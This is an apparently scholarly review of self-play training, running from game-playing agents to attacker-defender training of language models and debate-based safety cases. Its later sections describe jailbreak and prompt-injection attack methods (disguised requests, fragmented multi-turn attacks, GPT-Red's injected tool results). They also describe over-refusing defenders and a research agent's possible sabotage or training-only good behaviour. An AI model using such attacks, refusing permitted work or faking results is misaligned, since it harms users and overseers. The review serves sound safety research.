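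Two 2026 works did train new opponents against league-trained policies. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies a group that shares a resource and must resist a selfish member. Lower scores are better, and an unprotected group scores 6. Groups trained against a growing pool of exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with between 1.90 and 2.24 for groups trained against one fixed adversary, so the league reduced what a newly trained opponent could take.

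*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-rated policy from league training in a two-player game, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter succeeded in 94% of games from either side. The paper still concludes that league training and PSRO improve robustness compared with a policy trained without an opponent. A league can therefore reduce exploitability and still leave a policy that a dedicated opponent nearly always beats.

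### Closing gaps or moving them

AlphaStar's ablations show that a league closes some of the gaps left by self-play. Training against past versions largely prevents forgetting, and adding exploiters makes the main agent stronger against varied opponents. The league probably did more than exchange old weaknesses for new ones of the same size, because its results against the held-out strategies improved along with its rating.

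The ablations can't show how much of the problem remains, because their test opponents come from the league or from the human strategies that shaped it. The evidence from other opponents is mixed. People beat AlphaStar with a known but uncommon strategy, professionals gained ground on ROA-Star within 20 games, and a new exploiter beat another league-trained policy almost every time. But none of these tests compared the same agent trained with and without exploiters, so they don't show that leagues merely move gaps elsewhere. To find out, researchers would need to freeze agents trained each way and give new exploiters the same budget against each, starting some exploiters from something other than the human games the league used.

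## Meeting people who were not in the training population

Matches with people test a self-play program against opponents and partners that its training did not produce. If people repeatedly beat a program in the same way, they have found a real weakness, but if they fail to win, that is little evidence that the program has no weaknesses, as with trained exploiters. A program can also fail as a partner to people, because it can learn to cooperate perfectly with its own copies in a way that nobody else uses.

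### OpenAI Five against the public

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game over ten months. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 playable characters.

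From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, in what OpenAI (2019) announced as a test of how exploitable the program was. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the public ladder, these players knew what they were facing. They also met the same frozen program every time, so they could repeat whatever worked, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out. 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without these, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

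Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. One team won ten of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only four teams won even two games in a row.

According to ONE Esports, the most successful team spread out along the map's three main paths and avoided group fights with the program's heroes. They stopped the computer-controlled soldiers marching towards their base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the program's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings, and the program was slow to defend it.

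Self-play may have given OpenAI Five little practice against this strategy. Berner and colleagues write that the program relied heavily on large group battles. At one stage of development, all five of its heroes stayed together on a single path and fought whoever came. Copies with the same habit would seldom meet a team that split up and refused to fight. But lack of practice may not be the whole explanation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted by ONE Esports, called the program's hand-scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not change. He did think the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

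OpenAI had already found one such gap during development. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in one place, and either team can attack it. Early versions of the program always lost to it, so by the time the heroes were strong enough to win, the program had learned never to go near it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random in each training game, sometimes close to zero, so that even weak heroes could kill it and the program could learn that this was worthwhile.

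The ten wins by one team are good evidence of a real weakness, because the team used only legal moves against a program that did not change. The program's high win rate is much weaker evidence that it had few other weaknesses. If only one team in 10,000 would think of a particular winning strategy, there is a 73% chance that none of 3,193 teams would try it. Brockman drew a narrower conclusion, telling GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots.

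OpenAI Five was also far from unbeatable. OpenAI later trained a second program from scratch with the final version of its code and about a fifth of the computing power. The second program won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

### Why cooperation has no such guarantee

Dota 2 is zero-sum between the two teams, so an equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent, because the opponent's mistakes could only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two small games to show how this changes when the players share a reward. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that should earn both players 8 points, but both get 1, the worst possible result, when the person replies badly.

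Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. Two cooks sharing a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen, for example, work well if they both walk in the same direction and collide if they don't. Either direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, is a convention, a way of coordinating that works only because everybody follows it. If early self-play happens to favour clockwise, walking clockwise earns more reward, so the program does it more often. Soon both copies always walk clockwise, and the program has almost no experience with partners who go the other way.

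The gap doesn't show in the program's score, because two clockwise cooks score as high as any pair can. They are at a Nash equilibrium, so an exploiter would also score highest by walking clockwise and wouldn't reveal the gap either. The gap appears only in cross-play, meaning matches between agents that did not train together. If a task involves ten independent choices like this one, and each training run settles them at random, two separately trained agents have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

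Some conventions would puzzle any newcomer. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by playing together. The programs used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

### Diplomacy with and without human conventions

The board game Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version players may not talk, so allies have to guess which of them will attack and which will give support.

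*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human games. The first test was on a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players of this version, after a statistical correction for luck, even though they could practise against it beforehand. But DORA, like KataGo, could still be exploited, and an exploiter that started from DORA's own networks won 90.5% of its games against it.

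In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended heavily on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so a program as good as its opponents would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and plans ahead. The "human-start" program used DORA's learning method but began with networks trained on human games.

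| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start program | 2.2% |

A simple ranking by strength can't explain these scores. SearchBot does somewhat better than DORA when most of the players are SearchBots, but very badly when most are DORAs. Even when two runs of DORA differed only in their random starting point, an agent from one did badly among agents from the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settles into a different equilibrium, in which outsiders cannot compete.

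DORA could still beat weaker programs with human habits. It averaged 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, which only imitates people, while SearchBot averaged 49.4% against the same opponents. Skill can therefore make up for not knowing some human conventions. None of these seven-player tests included people, so they show only that DORA did poorly among programs that had learned from human play.

Starting from human games was not enough to keep the human conventions. The human-start program did best when the researchers stopped its training early and never updated the network that suggested its moves during training games. In a sequel, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried a less restrictive method. Their program, Diplodocus, chooses the policy π that maximises

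expected reward − λ·KL(π, human imitation policy)

The second term works like MMD's penalty for moving away from random play, but it penalizes distance from human play. Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves by assuming that they differ in λ, which sets how closely they follow human habits. It uses a low λ for its own moves, so it can depart from human play when that improves its expected result.

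Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. This is much better evidence about play with people than DORA's matches against other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone could not guarantee such a result even with infinite computing power, because there may be infinitely many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them.

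### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for a shared reward. The researchers trained one program by self-play, another in a population of programs that trained together, and a third with a model that imitated people. They built this model from about half of the roughly 16 games they had recorded between people in each kitchen layout. They then paired each program with a second imitation model, built from the other half.

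The self-play and population programs scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the imitation model. The imitation model's lower skill explains only part of the drop, because a program that had trained with it did far better. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot. When its partner filled the bottom pot, the program stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually acted as if its partner would circle in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

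Sixty people then played with one program each. The program that had practised with the imitation model did better than the other two in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the rest. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the self-play programs. A person who adapts to a program can therefore hide the gaps in its training coverage.

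OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample. It trained only with copies of itself but could still play on a team with people, which surprised its developers. Carroll and colleagues point out that success in games like Dota 2 may depend more on a program's individual skill than on coordination. A strong fighter helps its team even when it coordinates poorly, but a cook who blocks the only path to the stove holds the team up.

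### Practising with many kinds of partner

The imitation model might have helped because it behaved less predictably than a copy, not because it behaved like a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely. But two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got better results with fictitious co-play, a two-stage method that uses no human data.

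1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Keep three frozen copies of each: one untrained, one about half as good as the finished program, and the finished program.
2. Train a new program to cooperate with all 96 copies.

Partners from separate runs have different conventions, and the three copies have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new program has to adapt to them. If all the programs trained together, they would adapt to one another and tend to become alike.

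In a study with 114 people, the new program and its human partners served more soup on average than people paired with programs trained by self-play, in a shared population, or alongside an imitation model. People also preferred the new program as a partner. The imitation model learned from only half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison with the program trained alongside it doesn't show that human data are useless.

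Training with partners of varying skill helped more than adding training runs. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained copies, deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. One likely reason is that the people in the study often stood still, which fully trained programs rarely do. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with four training runs to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

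All the partners in fictitious co-play also learned from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants something else. The person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, but the program adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The program's training partners had different habits, but none preferred tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with a range of preferences, including some that lower the score.

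Another approach deliberately trains partners with different conventions. In a study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that a program trained this way beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner, while three other programs did not. This result comes from a single ring-shaped kitchen. Of 5,000 situations that arose in play with people, only 2,349 matched one convention with a probability above 50%, so a set of fixed conventions only loosely describes much of what people do.

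*CooT* (2025) tries to make programs adapt to a new partner based on the play so far. A program that can learn a partner's habits during a game should depend less on having encountered those habits in training. The paper's human study pairs each participant with seven programs in each of three kitchens.

### Language models paired with other models

Language models also have to deal with people and models they did not train with, for example when an assistant negotiates with another company's model, or when a debater trained before a model judge has to persuade a person. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) compared how four models played games with their own copies and with one another. The study used finished products and did not train them on the games, so it tests whether a model's behaviour with its copies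 predicts its behaviour with others, but not the effects of self-play training.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 50 rounds. If both players cooperate in a round, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. When asked to name an action without reasoning first, three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round with their own copies and with each other. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, defected in almost every round.

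When a larger model played Llama-3-8B, both defected almost throughout. Going by the reported figures, the larger model cooperated in no more than about three of the 50 rounds on average. Defecting was reasonable, because a player facing constant defection gets 1 point for defecting and nothing for cooperating. But 50 rounds of perfect cooperation between copies gave no indication of how the same model would act with a less cooperative partner. The contrast was weaker when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

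The larger models' cooperation also depended on the names of the actions. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square" without changing the game's structure, these models cooperated with their own copies only 36% to 52% of the time.

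## Language-model attackers and defenders trained together

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways round the refusals. Much safety training uses a fixed collection of known attacks, so the model may stay vulnerable to new ones. Several research groups therefore train an attacker alongside the defender, so that each has to keep adapting to the other. The defender then practises against whichever attacks the attacker finds.

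### The Self-RedTeam game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make it harder to recognise, or a harmless request to make it look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender then answers. Each role reasons in private before it writes. A separate classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

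Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, if the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In this version, a harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender's objective is to maximize the score, and the attacker's is to minimize it.

1. Suppose the defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt.
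2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the average score must already be −1.
3. But the defender could then refuse everything and average 0. It would gain by switching, so the pair was not at an equilibrium after all.

The second step allows the attacker to switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker can use only prompts it finds. If it never tries the one that works, training can settle without reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. Also, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can make mistakes.

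Liu and colleagues trained five models, four of which had already received standard safety training. The table gives results for those four on two public test sets. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak, before | After | Harmless XSTest requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
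| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6% | 53.9% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% | 48.9% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% | 37.2% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% | 21.4% | 92.4% | 94.9% |

These are large improvements, but the models are still far from the equilibrium in the theorem. By the end of training, the defender almost always gave harmless answers to its own attacker. But the trained models still gave harmful answers to 21% to 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, even though their training requests also came from WildJailbreak. Training against the attacker had evidently not prepared them for much of the test.

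Training against a changing attacker helped on WildJailbreak, where the 14-billion-parameter defender gave harmful answers to 37.2% of requests after self-play, compared with 50.5% when Liu and colleagues trained it on fixed prompts. The two versions were about equal on another set of known attacks. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over a whole conversation, still succeeded against the self-play model 66% of the time, down from 76% before training.

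Self-play also made the attacks more varied. By a measure of similarity in meaning, they were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

### Safe but useless equilibria

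The theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer scores above 0. The defender can then do no better than refuse, and the attacker cannot gain by changing prompts, because a defender that always refuses scores 0 on any prompt. A perfect defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with all others, also scores 0 against this attacker, so the scores from play are the same for both defenders.

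As in other games, a Nash equilibrium puts little constraint on replies to moves the opponent never makes, including whether those replies are safe. The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the defender answers a prompt with a helpful, safe answer worth 0.5 80% of the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other 20%. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An attacker that can hold the defender's score to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the defender can still give harmful answers to it at equilibrium.

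*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The paper proves that a defender meeting this standard gives only safe answers, provided a safe fallback always exists. The standard also rules out blanket refusal wherever a helpful answer scores higher. But MAGIC's defender, too, trains only on prompts its attacker writes, so training cannot enforce the standard on other prompts.

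Self-RedTeam's rewards penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. If both amounts are 1, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on each harmful prompt and 0 on each harmless one. With equal numbers of each, it averages 1, while a defender that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2. The attacker earns a bonus for keeping harmless requests harmless, so the defender continues to see them. Refusing everything is therefore not an equilibrium if the defender can recognise at least some harmless prompts. The XSTest results also show no sign of blanket refusal.

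The penalty complicates the theorem. To apply the theorem to their actual training, Liu and colleagues limit the game to defenders that meet certain conditions, such as not refusing harmless requests. They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the third step of the proof has the defender refuse everything, which those conditions forbid. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely. Such a defender may not exist if some harmful and harmless prompts look the same.

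### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one network as both attacker and defender. Training makes successful attacks and safe answers more likely, and failed attacks and harmful answers less likely. These updates all change the same weights, so improving one role can damage the other. They argue that the network settles into a compromise where neither role is strong and the attacker puts little pressure on the defender.

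A short calculation shows when this would happen. Let d be the change to the weights that would most improve the defender's answers, and a the change that would most improve the attacker's prompts. Self-play applies d + a. For a small step of size η, each role's improvement against the other's previous behaviour is approximately

defender's gain = η(|d|² + d·a)

attacker's gain = η(|a|² + d·a)

The term d·a is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they conflict. With separate weights, this term disappears. If d and a both have length 1, the outcome depends only on the angle between them:

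- At 90 degrees, both roles improve as fast as they would with separate weights.
- At 120 degrees, they improve half as fast.
- At 180 degrees, neither improves at all.
- At 60 degrees, they improve one and a half times as fast.

The argument therefore shows that shared weights can stall training, but not that they must, because d·a need not be negative. The attacker and defender have different instructions, and a large network may be able to keep their behaviour separate. La Malfa and colleagues' equations do not settle the question, because they define the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's, so one side's gain is the other's loss even if they share no weights. Likewise, any attacker learns to drop attacks that fail, whether or not it shares a network with the defender.

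There is some evidence of conflict in practice. Liu and colleagues found it critical to rescale the rewards separately for each role, so that one model could learn from opposing signals.

La Malfa and colleagues tested an alternative that freezes the base model and trains two adapters (small sets of added weights), one for each role. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. The last column covers seven measures of how well the models resist harmful requests.

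| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | Measures on which adapters beat Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 7 of 7 |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 3 of 7, with 1 tie |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 2 of 7 |

This pattern would make sense if small networks had less room to keep the roles apart. But the methods differ in how much they train as well as in whether the roles share weights. Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model, while the adapters add only about 1% to 3% to its size and leave the original weights unchanged. Giving both roles a single shared adapter would be a cleaner test of weight sharing. La Malfa and colleagues also measured much smaller gains from Self-RedTeam than Liu and colleagues did, so some of the difference may come from how they ran or tested it.

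The evidence about the attacker is stronger. Against the same untrained model, attackers with their own adapter succeeded on 35% of 100 requests at 3 billion parameters, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 7 billion, the figures were 24% and 9%. The separately trained attackers wrote longer prompts with more varied wording, but their prompts were about as similar to one another in meaning as Self-RedTeam's were, so they didn't clearly cover more kinds of attack. Training with separate adapters also sometimes broke down, and the model produced nonsense.

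Other teams use two full models, one as attacker and one as defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Its method, AdvGame, also avoids strictly opposed rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, and the defender does not become robust. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

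In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, then update the attacker and defender in turn. On disguised harmful prompts from the WildGuardTest test set, MAGIC reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. At 14 billion parameters, the rates were 0.9% for MAGIC and 6.5% for Self-RedTeam, though MAGIC's model answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests (88.8% against 92.4%).

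MAGIC's lead may come from its separate weights, but its attacker also had a head start, and the classifier that scored the tests had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. Joint training seems to have mattered mainly for usefulness. With the attacker frozen, the 7-billion-parameter defender gave fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak (12.7%, against 19.8% with joint training), but it also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless requests (81.2% against 94.5%). Wen and colleagues also report that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial examples, much as AlphaStar's exploiters depended on human games.

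### Attacks spread over several requests

An attacker can also split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, extends the game to such attacks.

They prove that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent requests cannot, in general, be both perfectly safe and helpful. The same request may be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful plan in another. If the difference lies further back than the defender can see, it must treat both conversations alike, so it either helps the attacker or refuses the innocent user. A defender that tracks the relevant history can avoid this under certain conditions. If that history has m relevant pieces, the defender may have to distinguish 2^m possible histories, although storing which one has occurred takes only m bits.

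Blanket refusal remains an equilibrium in this longer game if the rewards count only safety against malicious users. *Reflections and Fragments* instead proposes finding the defender with the best worst-case helpfulness among those that never fail on safety.

The experiments again use separate adapters for the attacker and defender. On requests held out from training, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against a trained Qwen defender, down from 17.0%, and 48.5% of the time against a trained Gemma defender, down from 63.0%. These tests used the untrained model as the attacker, so they don't measure the worst case.

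The trained defenders also refused more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's defender reduced attack success from 42.1% to 36.2%, but it refused 10.6% of harmless requests, up from 0.1%. For Qwen, attack success fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution instead of better recognition of attacks.

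### When the attacker stops exploring

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated separate attacker and defender models in turn and mixed in harmless requests to discourage the defender from refusing everything. Although both models were being trained, the attacker tended to collapse onto a narrow range of attacks, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defender may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

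An attacker's success rate can also rise while its attacks get worse. Over three rounds of joint training in *CHASE* (2026), the defender improved on five kinds of attack held out from training, with its average harm score falling from 0.272 after the first round to 0.115 after the third. The attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successes became much less convincing, with their score falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. As with AlphaStar's exploiters, this could mean that the defender had few serious weaknesses left or that the attacker had become bad at finding them.

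### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI has used this kind of training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that concentrates on prompt injection, which means putting instructions meant to take over a model's behaviour into text the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The basic training loop has five steps.

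1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where it may insert material.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version.
3. Check that the attack obeys the rules, and give the attacker no reward if it doesn't.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, reward the defender for resisting and finishing the original task, and update both.

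Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at beating almost every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply cycling between old attacks.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, however, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to repeat the same strategies. They give no figures for these comparisons. Self-RedTeam kept its attacks varied with one defender, so collapse is not inevitable, but the systems differ in too many ways to tell why.

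OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. With a single defender, an attacker that has found one reliable method has little reason to look for another until the defender learns to resist it. If several defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker gets more reward by learning what works on each. In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. The defenders did not learn during the run, so the variety came from having several of them.

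OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of its GPT-5.6 model and tested the model in several ways.

- **Held-out attacks and tasks.** GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the stronger half was kept for testing. OpenAI also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. Robustness on these tests rose above 50% and reached up to 89%.
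- **A new exercise with GPT-Red.** In scenarios modelled on a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- **Human attacks.** None of the attacks that people wrote for that competition worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.6, after it corrected one grading error.

The held-out tasks are good evidence that the training carries over to new settings. The other two results are weaker evidence about unknown attacks. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so GPT-Red was a familiar opponent even in new scenarios. The people in the competition wrote their attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues do not describe a test in which a new attacker trains against the finished system, which is the kind of test the updated KataGo networks failed.

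The rules of the game also limit what GPT-Red can find. It can change only one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. It found more working attacks than human testers in the competition's scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find situations or whole classes of attack that it missed.

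## What debate assumes about exploration

An attacker that trains alongside a chat model is useful only while it keeps finding new attacks. Debate similarly depends on exploration. The case for debate is that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one, but this helps only if training finds the winning arguments.

### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a liar loses to a good enough opponent, and they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. Whether lying is harder is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between settings.

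One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, says seven. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the other debater, Bob, picks which half to examine next.

1. Alice says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob picks 9 to 16.
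2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
3. Alice says there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15, and the judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too, so Bob always has a winning choice. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the right answer at the start. The judge only has to add up the figures and check one number at the end. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

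Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on its length. They present this as an analogy because they don't expect real debaters to play perfectly.

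### Where training comes in

The proof assumes perfect debaters, so Irving and colleagues state separately their hope that self-play, or something like it, can find an approximate equilibrium. Pfau (2025) makes the same distinction in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. A developer needs both a debate game in which every equilibrium is honest and empirical evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

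Suppose Bob has only ever picked the lower half in the prime-counting game. Alice can hide every error in the upper half and win. The proof still holds, because Bob could refute Alice in four rounds, but training can't reward Bob for picking the upper half until he tries it. With only two options, a little randomness in Bob's choices would soon fix this. In an ordinary-language debate, the decisive objection is one of an enormous number of things Bob could say, so randomness is much less likely to find it.

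The 2018 paper's experiment avoided this difficulty because its debaters did not learn. A judge network had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters then each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Before each move they searched 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could choose the most promising of nine wrong digits. This is good evidence that honesty has an advantage in this game, but it does not show that debaters would learn the winning moves through training.

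### A safety case in four claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for example spending 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger that Buhl and colleagues examine is sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument needs four claims:

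1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, in which no strategy, tried or untried, would earn either of them much more.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends most directly on exploration. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three parts: that debaters with realistic computing power could play such an equilibrium, that training has converged, and that it has converged to a global equilibrium. A proof could establish the first part. Rewards that have stopped rising are evidence for the second but weak evidence for the third, because rewards also stop rising when neither debater tries anything new.

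The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the safety case was developed, acknowledges this gap in the online version. It considers deliberate under-exploration the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but calls this mostly a hunch. It has no good evidence against the simpler possibility that training gets stuck. The KataGo results make that possibility hard to dismiss, because a serious weakness survived tens of millions of games without any deliberate avoidance.

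The second claim concerns the rules and the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that a debate would usually reach the truth if it followed every argument and counterargument to its end and put each one to the judge. Such a debate would be too large to run, so they want a game that follows only one path but whose equilibrium gives nearly the same answers. The judge's systematic errors could prevent this. So could an argument that uses the same word in different senses in different branches, because the judge sees only the end of one branch.

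To support the third claim, the developers keep training the system while they use it. They continue to evaluate every answer and action through debate, with the same rewards as before. This is meant to correct mistakes in new situations and to deal with a model that behaved well only during training.

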